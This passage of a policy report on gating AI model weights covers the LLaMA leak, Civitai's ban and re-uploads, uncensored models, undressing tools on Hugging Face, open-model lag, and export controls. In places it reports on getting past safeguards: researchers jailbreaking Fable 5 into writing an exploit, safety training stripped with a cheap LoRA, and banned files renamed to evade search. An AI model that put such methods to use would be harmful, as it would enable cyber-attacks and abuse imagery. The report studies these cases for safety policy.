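Meta began taking applications for access to LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It had said it would approve researchers case by case, CyberScoop reports. About a week later, a 4chan user posted a link to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people who have a file send pieces of it directly to one another, so Meta had no central copy to remove. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, close to the size of the model in the running example.

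One researcher compared the leaked files with those Meta had distributed and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The files would probably have differed if Meta had put a different fingerprint in each recipient's copy. An investigator would therefore have had to trace the leaker through download records or the forum rather than the weights.

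Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies of LLaMA or links to it. GitHub (2023) applied Meta's notice of 20 March to a network of 403 repositories, or project folders, because Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed its rights to the same extent as the original. The takedowns made LLaMA harder to find on well-known sites but did not affect the torrents. 4chan members already claimed to be running the model on their own machines, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

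In June 2023, US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering the model only through an interface or in a Meta-controlled environment. They complained that Meta had put a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors. Most of the harms they described were predictions, and their main example of LLaMA in use was people automating their conversations on a dating app. The leak shows that restricted access can fail quickly, but it is weak evidence of how much harm follows.

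Meta did not tighten access in response. It said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune (2023), and in July it offered the next version, Llama 2, to businesses as well as researchers. Meta cited more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA as evidence of demand. Llama 2 drew more than 150,000 download requests in about a week (Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023)).

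Careful vetting would be difficult at that scale. Spending five minutes on each of 150,000 requests would take 12,500 hours, or a week's work for about 310 people. Five minutes is also too little to find out who controls an organisation.

### Civitai bans models of real people

Civitai is a site where people share image-generation models and the small add-on files that adapt them. In 2023 it prohibited sexual depictions of real people but still allowed models of them. Gorwa and Veale note that its staff seemed to check such models only if the uploader had labelled them as depicting a real person, which someone making abusive images was unlikely to do. Some users responded to the new rules by downloading their favourite celebrity models in case Civitai removed them.

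In May 2025, Civitai went further and banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai attributed the ban partly to new American and European rules. Civitai also had to stop taking card payments from 23 May because it had lost its payment processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

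Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models, but it first gave the original uploaders short notice. Its users were already organising an archive on the chat service Discord. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had since re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, some with software that transferred files in batches. Storage would have been no obstacle, because if each file took up 150 megabytes, all 50,000 would total 7.5 terabytes and fit on one large hard disk.

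The archivists gave the copies uninformative names so that searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. They also built a website where users could enter a model's old name, old address or hash and get a link to the new copy. A registry of hashes can therefore help people find a banned file as well as help others remove it.

Two researchers at the University of Zurich had a spreadsheet listing the hash of every deleted model, and 404 Media's reporter used their data to find the re-uploads. With that list, Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies automatically, though not altered ones. When the article appeared, Hugging Face had not answered questions about whether it would moderate the files. Its rules prohibited sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people.

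The re-uploads came to roughly a tenth of the deleted models. That fraction could be too low, because the archivists were still working and may have stored other copies elsewhere. It also isn't weighted by popularity. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, the re-uploads could account for much more than a tenth of the deleted models' use.

### Models with their safety limits removed

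Chatbots are usually trained to refuse dangerous requests, but many people publish versions without that training. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) counted these versions by searching Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" in the names, labels and descriptions of models. Removing duplicates and other kinds of model left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. New repositories had appeared at an increasing rate, especially in the second half of 2024, before growth slowed in 2025.

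The repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads, with no count available for about a tenth of the repositories. One person may download the same model repeatedly, for example each time they rent a new cloud server, so this is not a count of users. For comparison, one popular unmodified model had 38.4 million downloads. The search could also have picked up models that still had their safety training, because its keywords included "roleplay" and "unlock".

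Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models on 50 unsafe requests. They complied at least partly with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. He chose large, recent models from different families instead of a random sample, so the average may not hold for all 8,608. The test also did not check whether the models' instructions would have worked.

Sokhansanj cites a team that spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model, the same size as the one in the running example. The team used a LoRA add-on, and laboratory 12 could do the same if it had readable weights.

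Gates on the original models did not prevent any of this. Sokhansanj attributed 4,386 of the repositories to Meta's Llama models, more than to any other family, although Meta had required people to request access to Llama 2. He notes that people who re-host a model may not require the original publisher's login, so others can download it without leaving their details. Some licences expressly allow such re-hosting. In *Disable "gated access", it is Apache 2*, the Hugging Face user kno10 pointed out to one publisher that its licence let anyone upload an ungated copy, and had considered doing so simply because the gate was inconvenient. A developer that wanted a gate to last would have to forbid redistribution in the licence and then enforce that ban.

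The top five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads and the top 20 supplied 85.8%, so Hugging Face could disrupt much of the supply by acting against 20 accounts. But Civitai's users rebuilt part of a much larger collection with only a chat group and some free software, and anyone who had already downloaded a modified model would still have it.

### Undressing tools on a host's own servers

Hugging Face also runs models for visitors through "Spaces", small web applications, many of them free, that let people use a model in a browser. Each request goes through Hugging Face's servers, so the company has the same control over use of these models as a hosted service does.

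In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested how well it used that control. They gave nine models that powered leading image-editing Spaces in June 2026 an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to make the person topless. Seven of the nine complied. Because the request was plain, the result is better evidence of missing safeguards than of users' ability to evade them.

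They also collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of that group checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture.

To find out what visitors wanted, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces of their own that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages:

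| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| To undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. But it could also be too high, because they counted identical requests once, and ordinary requests such as "remove background" are more likely to be repeated word for word than long sexual descriptions. People who received an error may also have reworded their request and tried again. Even so, hundreds of attempts in a week on Spaces with no reputation suggest considerable demand for such tools.

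The researchers did not test private or gated Spaces, so the results don't show whether a gate would have reduced the abuse. They told Hugging Face about their findings before publication. On 5 August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reported that the group had also built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces that can produce such images. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited this use, and the company could enforce them by filtering requests or shutting down a Space, as Anthropic shut off its hosted models in June 2026.

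### Evidence that gates and takedowns help

Gates do turn some people away. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, an applicant complained of being refused access to a model on Hugging Face after being granted it on Meta's own site. Another user replied that Meta's employees decide such requests by hand and had probably reached a different result the second time, and suggested using another available model. If the same person can be both approved and refused, the gate is a poor test of who is dangerous, and an applicant who can use another model loses little by being refused.

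The Civitai ban offers better evidence because it affected a whole community. When Civitai announced the ban, 404 Media, which had criticised the site for years, predicted that it would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, at least for a time. The later re-uploads give this prediction some support. Before the ban, anyone could search Civitai for a celebrity's name and see sample images. Afterwards, a user had to know about the archivists' website, which at first had only a fraction of the models. That might deter someone acting on impulse, though a determined person could manage it easily.

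Takedowns and rules also affect which services will run a model for the public. Sokhansanj found only one modified model among the 529 on OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers. Most people who want such a model therefore have to download it and supply their own hardware, which some can't do.

For biological models, a publisher could ask for stronger evidence than an email address. Hugging Face's *Request access to My-Gated-Model*, a sample gate, requires applicants to give their affiliation and a link to a certificate from a research training course. The link would let a publisher confirm that an applicant had completed the course, but not that they had good intentions. Most of the potentially dangerous biological tools in the assessment described earlier were fully open, so they provide no evidence about how well gates work.

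If a gated biological model never appeared on a public site, that would be encouraging but hard to interpret. Few people have the training to use such a model, and those who do would rarely have a reason to post it on 4chan. Someone who stole a copy to make a weapon would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

### Why the known cases can mislead

Published cases are an incomplete record of how well gates work, and nobody knows whether they make gates look better or worse overall. A leak makes the news when someone posts a link, but people who leave the page rather than give their name on a form go unreported, which makes gates look less effective than they are. The published cases also miss recipients who quietly pass the weights to a friend, and this makes gates look more effective.

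Calculating a leak rate from the LLaMA case also requires knowing how many researchers Meta had approved. One leak among 100 recipients would be 1%, but one among 5,000 would be 0.02%. The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved. A developer that gates a dangerous model should publish how many applicants it approved and refused, and how many leaks it knows of, so that others can judge whether the gate works.

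Download counts could help measure deterrence if interpreted carefully. Suppose a model had 1,000 downloads a week, and the number fell to 600 after its publisher added a gate. The gate might have put off 400 people a week, but some of them may have found an ungated copy elsewhere, as kno10 warned. The count also would not show how many of the 400 meant harm, and most would probably be students or hobbyists who did not want to fill in a form.

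A better test of takedowns would compare the downloads of each deleted Civitai model with the later downloads of its copies on Hugging Face, using the hashes to match them. A sharp fall in downloads would suggest that the ban reduced use as well as availability, though the comparison would leave out copies that people shared privately.

### What encryption and attestation would have changed

The methods described in earlier sections would have helped most with the LLaMA leak. Encryption alone would have made little difference, because a researcher with the key could have posted it along with the file. If Meta had released the key only to attested servers running approved software, an ordinary researcher would have had to exploit a software flaw or attack the hardware to get readable weights.

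This protection would have removed much of what made Meta's release useful. Meta would have had to exclude every researcher whose GPUs lacked a confidential mode. Hawley and Blumenthal themselves acknowledged that access to the full model allows research and testing that closed systems do not readily permit.

The other failures had different causes:

| Failure | Would encryption and attestation have helped? |
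|---|---|
| An applicant gives a false identity | No, because the broker would send the key to an approved impostor |
| An approved user keeps the model after rejection | Yes, if the key stays in protected hardware and the lease expires |
| Users save Civitai's models before the ban | No, because they already had unencrypted files |
| People remove a model's safety training | Only if the original had never been available in readable form |
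| A host runs undressing tools | No, because the host already controls the servers |

The Civitai models also differ from the running example because the people who made these add-ons wanted to share them, while a developer that encrypts its model wants to limit who can use it. Civitai imposed the restriction later, under pressure from payment companies and lawmakers. A key broker could have helped only if the makers of the underlying image models had gated those models from the start and approved only software that refused unregistered add-ons. The gate would also have had to work on home graphics cards, which NVIDIA's attestation does not cover.

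## How much misuse would gating prevent when other models are available?

Even a gate that nobody gets past may prevent little misuse, because the people it turns away can use another model. Suppose people would make 1,000 abusive images a month with a new image model if anyone could download it, and 950 with the best model already available. A perfect gate would then prevent 50 images a month. In general,

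misuse prevented = (A − S) × t

Here A is monthly misuse if the model were open, S is monthly misuse with the best ungated substitute, and t is the number of months the gate makes a difference. That period ends when someone leaks the model or an equally capable ungated one appears. The formula leaves out misuse by approved recipients, which continues until the developer notices it.

### How far behind open models are

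Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many tests. That is about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber-attack skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network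 result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Newer figures are similar. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up how much earlier a closed model had first reached the same score as each major open release. Most of the flagship models he lists were two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind its closed equivalent. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

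*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, 6-7 months behind on cyber tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used other tests and put it about four months behind, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

The true gap could be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into nearly eight months. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

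An average is also a poor guide to a model that is far ahead of its rivals. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concludes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and gave it to selected defenders. On 28 August, 143 days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). When Anthropic tested both on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

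Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may have an interest in stressing the danger of open models, although Kumari reports that its findings broadly matched CAISI's. GLM-5.3 was further behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, scoring 54.4% on the Chrome test against 78.0% by Z.ai's own figures, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The case shows how soon a substitute can appear, but Anthropic never distributed the Mythos weights, so it does not show how long a gate on 200 laboratories would hold.

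Substitutes for a gated model can be free to download but hard to run. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, more than one B200 GPU can hold, and Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware. The best open model that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below the leading model on a general index, a much larger gap than four months of progress would produce.

However, anyone can pay a hosting company to run the larger models. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The substitute may even be cheaper than the original. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

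### Why biological and image models may not follow the average

None of these measurements covers models that design proteins or generate images, and AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other abilities. Even among general models, the lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months across tasks.

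Open chatbots catch up quickly partly because many well-funded companies build similar products from similar public text. A biological model might depend on laboratory measurements that only one institute has and few companies would pay to repeat, so the closest open model could be years behind. But there could also be no lag, because most of the potentially dangerous biological tools in the assessment described earlier were already fully open, and a new tool might add little to what anyone can download.

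Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate with an abusive image only needs it to be convincing. The study of 4chan requests suggests that open models already produce images that the site's users accept, so a new closed model might lead every image benchmark by six months without enabling much more abuse. It would matter more if it could do something that open models do badly, such as making long, realistic videos from one photograph.

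### How distillation can shorten the delay

A gated model can also help someone build its substitute. In distillation, a developer collects the answers of one model, the teacher, and adjusts another, the student, to minimise

loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the teacher's answer, and P is the probability that the student would give the same answer. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so protected hardware does not prevent distillation. If laboratory 12 made 10,000 queries a day and each answer had 500 tokens, it could collect 150 million tokens of training data in 30 days. A biological model's predictions could also be used as training data. Whether the data would be enough depends on the ability the laboratory wanted to copy and how capable the student already was.

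The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder argues that distillation, if it happened, would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored only 32.2% on the Chrome test, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for cyber-attacks, so anyone copying its public models would get few such answers to train on.

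If that explanation is right, filtering a model's answers also slows down its imitators. But a developer could not filter as strictly for approved security teams, because those teams would need the same answers an imitator would want. The developer could limit the number of queries instead, but that would also hinder legitimate work.

A competitor may not need distillation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company says the model's score on the Chrome test rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in one version. Gating another developer's model would not have prevented this training.

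### How the number of recipients affects the delay

The gate also stops preventing misuse if a recipient leaks the model before a substitute appears. In the earlier example, 200 laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the model in a year, which made the chance of at least one leak 87%. With 10 laboratories, it would be about 10%. The 1% rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often approved recipients leak gated models.

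How much a leak matters depends on when a substitute would have arrived. Let s be the chance of getting through a year without a leak, and T the number of years until an equally capable ungated model appears. If a leak is equally likely at any time, the gate lasts on average

(1 − sᵀ) / (−ln s) years

The table compares a general model, for which a substitute arrives in four months, with an unusual biological model, for which a substitute might take five years.

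| Recipients | Chance of a leak in a year | Average delay, substitute in 4 months | Average delay, substitute in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at 1% each | 87% | 2.9 months | 6 months |
| 200 at 0.1% each | 18% | 3.9 months | 3.2 years |
| 10 at 1% each | 10% | 3.9 months | 3.9 years |

If a substitute is four months away, cutting the number of recipients from 200 to 10 gains only about one month of delay and denies the model to 190 laboratories. If the substitute is five years away, the same cut gains more than three years. The calculation assumes that a leaked model reaches everyone at once. That roughly fits the LLaMA weights, which reached a public forum within about a week, but not a thief who keeps a stolen model secret.

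If all the laboratories run the same serving software, one flaw could expose the model at any of them. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone finds such a flaw and uses it to publish the weights. The chance of a leak would rise from about 10% to 14% with 10 laboratories, and would be about 6% even with one. Giving the model to fewer laboratories does little to prevent this kind of leak, so the developer would have to review the software more carefully or have laboratories use different versions. But different versions would mean more software to review, and the weights could leak through the least secure one.

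A common cause can also make a leak less likely. If each laboratory's entire 1% risk came from the same event, either all 200 would leak or none would, and the chance of any leak would be 1%, compared with 87% if the risks were independent. An estimate based only on the number of laboratories could therefore be too high or too low.

### Hosting, withholding and removing data

A developer worried about misuse could choose a different safeguard, or combine several.

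| Safeguard | What it prevents | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Gated distribution | Use by people without approval, and further use after a lease lapses | Use on unsupported hardware, and most research into the model's internals |
| Hosted access | The same, plus requests that the provider detects and blocks | Control over their data, use without a connection, and research into the internals |
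| Withholding the model | All outside use, unless someone steals it | Any use of the model |
| Removing dangerous training data | Some harmful abilities, even in leaked copies | Help with related beneficial work |

Hosted access should usually prevent more misuse than gated distribution, because the 200 laboratories have no weights to leak and the provider can improve its filters after release. This works only if the provider acts against misuse, which Hugging Face often failed to do with the undressing tools on its servers. The argument for gated distribution therefore depends on users who cannot send their data to an outside provider, such as some hospitals and security teams.

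Those users would not get every benefit of open weights. One benefit AISI lists is that users can depend on the model because the provider cannot change or withdraw it, but a lease is designed to let the developer withdraw it. A hospital that built a service around a leased model would have to accept the risk of losing access to the model.

Withholding a model prevents the most misuse at first, but it does not stop competitors from catching up. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from everyone, GLM-5.3 could still have appeared 143 days later, and defenders would have lost their head start. Kumari reports that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Governments could try to delay competing models by restricting them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* describes White House plans to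 ban specific Chinese models.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is the only one of the four safeguards that still works in a leaked copy. If a biological model had never learned from data on dangerous viruses, a thief would have to find that data and train the model further. This could be a serious obstacle if the data is scarce. It would be a weak obstacle for image models, because users already share small add-on files that supply missing abilities. The method hardly works for cyber models, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to attack.

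Removing dangerous data from training could also deprive vaccine researchers of knowledge they need about the same viruses, whereas gating would let approved researchers use that knowledge. The developer could offer both an open model trained without the data and a gated one trained with it, but it would have to pay for at least some of the training twice.

### What a gate could add for each kind of model

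For image models that do roughly what Stable Diffusion and Wan already do, a gate would add almost no delay, because someone it turned away could download an alternative the same day. It might deter people who act on impulse, but so would an ordinary hosted service with a good filter, with much less burden on hobbyists. A gate might help for some months with a model that had a distinctly new ability. Epoch AI found that the abilities of the best general models reach home graphics cards within a year, which suggests that the advantage would not last long if image models follow a similar course.

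Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the delay from gating cyber models, assuming no leaks. AISI describes this period as time for defenders to prepare, so its value depends on how quickly they fix the vulnerabilities they find. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 and cites a report that it strained emergency response teams. Fixes can also help attackers while users wait for them. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

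Opinions differ on whether defenders would do better without a gate. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes such defences could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that hospitals can't change tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can. This supports giving defenders a head start, but if the gate admits only large companies, hospitals would have to wait for access too.

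Z.ai tried a much shorter delay, giving GLM-5.3 to selected security partners two weeks before publishing the weights. It also planned to keep the most sensitive functions for verified users. Several developers released modified versions within days of the launch. Two weeks is enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but many organisations take longer to install an update.

Gating a biological model could delay misuse by anywhere from no time to several years. If the model is similar to existing open tools, a gate would mainly inconvenience researchers. If it is the first with a dangerous new ability, and especially if it was trained on data that others cannot easily obtain, a gate could be far more useful than one on a cyber model. But the developer would have to approve few recipients and protect their machines well. Before release, the developer could ask specialists to attempt the same harmless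 stand-in tasks with the new model and with the best open tools. If they did about as well with the open tools, there would be little reason to gate the new model.

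## Who would control revocation, and what could go wrong?

In the running example, the developer decides when laboratory 12 loses access. A chipmaker, a hosting site or a government could hold that power instead, or several organisations could share it. Whoever can shut out laboratory 12 can also shut out the other 199, whether by mistake, under pressure or to gain an advantage over them.

### Five possible controllers

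| Controller | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests for keys and renewals, and anything else the approved software reports | New keys, leases and updates for its own model | Its government and the courts |
| Chipmaker | Requests to check its chips' certificates | Attestation for one chip or a whole product line | Its government and the courts |
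| Hosting site | Accounts, uploads and downloads | Further downloads from that site | Governments and courts where it operates |
| National regulator | What companies report, and any intelligence it has | Any company within its jurisdiction | Courts and the legislature |
| Several parties who sign together | What they agree to share | Renewals, if enough of them refuse | Any government with power over enough of them |

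The developer can act most precisely, because it can refuse one laboratory's renewal without affecting the others. But it may hesitate to cut off a paying customer, and outsiders might never learn that it had ignored a warning.

A chipmaker could stop vouching for laboratory 12's GPUs, but it doesn't know which model they run, so the laboratory would lose every service that relies on attestation, including those it had used properly. A hosting site could delete the encrypted file, which would stop new downloads but leave laboratory 12's copy working.

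A regulator may know things the developer can't find out, for example from an intelligence report on who really owns laboratory 12. It can also order the developer, the chipmaker and the hosting site to act together if all three are under its jurisdiction. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict a particular AI model, the first known case according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

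### Eighteen days of export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its filters blocked many requests related to cyber-attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

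Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic to immediately deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

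The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks compared the danger to that of a working cyber weapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety.

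Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. In Anthropic's own tests of other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result. If the result is right, the order denied attackers very little, because they could have used another model.

On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Officials had in effect replaced a nationality test with a list of approved organisations. The developer of a gated model would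 have such a list from the start.

On 30 June, the Commerce Department ended the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, while Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit more Mythos 5 partners. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless coding requests.

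The order received little outside review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through other departments and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Legion, a legal technology company, sued because its Canadian developers had lost access (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit never settled whether the order was lawful.

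A gated model would be almost as easy to withdraw. If the developer received a similar order, it could stop renewing the 24-hour leases, and all 200 laboratories would lose the model within a day. Its registry would also let it comply more narrowly, by refusing foreign laboratories while American ones kept access.

### Approving GPT-5.6 one customer at a time

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked for a limited launch, according to SAN (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview, The Information reported. The preview had 20 partners, and Altman said in the memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" (Quartz (2026)).

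OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it. Its executives said they couldn't share details of how officials made the decisions, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The public release came on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began, once OpenAI had the government's approval (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)).

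Starting with a few customers avoids the sudden loss that Fable 5's users suffered, because nobody has yet built a service on the model. It is also practical when there are only 20 names to check. But a company left off the list had no published criteria to meet and no obvious way to object.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. The president's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to new models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not take part. A developer that hears this after the Anthropic order may not feel free to refuse.

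### Does using a model count as exporting it?

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule adding model weights to the list of controlled exports. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. Reddie notes that openly published weights had been exempt from the licence requirement because nobody could contain them after publication.

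Commerce had no general rule on model weights when it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to every foreign national.

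US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". According to the Harvard Law Review, letting a foreigner put questions to a model probably does not count, because the user never sees the weights. The Commerce Department's export bureau has previously said that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. However, the rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

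The government would have a stronger case with a gated model. If the broker sent a key to a Canadian laboratory that already had the encrypted file, working weights would have left the country. But a Canadian employee at an American laboratory who could only query a model inside a TEE would raise the same legal question as a Fable 5 user.

Gating could also make export controls easier to enforce. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as goods that inspectors can track by serial number. The 1,600 approved servers would be such a chokepoint until someone extracted the weights.

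A developer that wanted to publish its model weights might claim a free speech right to do so. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so a student, Daniel Bernstein, needed a licence to publish his encryption program online. A federal judge ruled that code is speech. The government then relaxed the rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on appeal. SAN notes that no court has decided whether model weights deserve the same protection, and some legal scholars think they do not.

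### China's draft controls

In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists the thresholds for large models:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of computing
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top 10 on relevant leaderboards

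The draft also covers models trained on important Chinese data and AI agents meant for sensitive settings such as defence. It would control the transfer of weights but not use through a website, an app or a programming interface, which is the kind of hosted access that the US order cut off. The ministries invited comments until 15 November.

Thresholds based on size would miss many specialised models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so if the developer had trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be

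6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

This is about one-sixteenth of the draft's figure and below the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union presumes that a general model poses a systemic risk. A biological design model could be far smaller and still dangerous.

The effect on open models depends on how officials grant licences. A ministry spokesperson said open-source technologies would get immediate clearance on filing, but an analyst quoted by Shivam found it unclear what that would mean in practice. Weights that are already public would reportedly be exempt. When news of earlier talks between the ministry and developers emerged, Webster (2026) noted in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that withdrawing such weights would have no practical effect.

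### Suspending the wrong laboratory

Suppose the approved software reports suspicious use and wrongly flags 1% of honest laboratories each month. If 198 of the 200 laboratories are honest, it would raise about 24 false alarms a year. If it also flags each of the two dishonest laboratories once that year, only 2 of about 26 alarms, or 8%, would be correct.

Whether the developer should suspend a laboratory on such weak evidence depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the laboratory is misusing the model, H the harm a suspension would prevent, and C the cost of suspending an honest laboratory. Suspension is worthwhile on average if

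p > C / (C + H)

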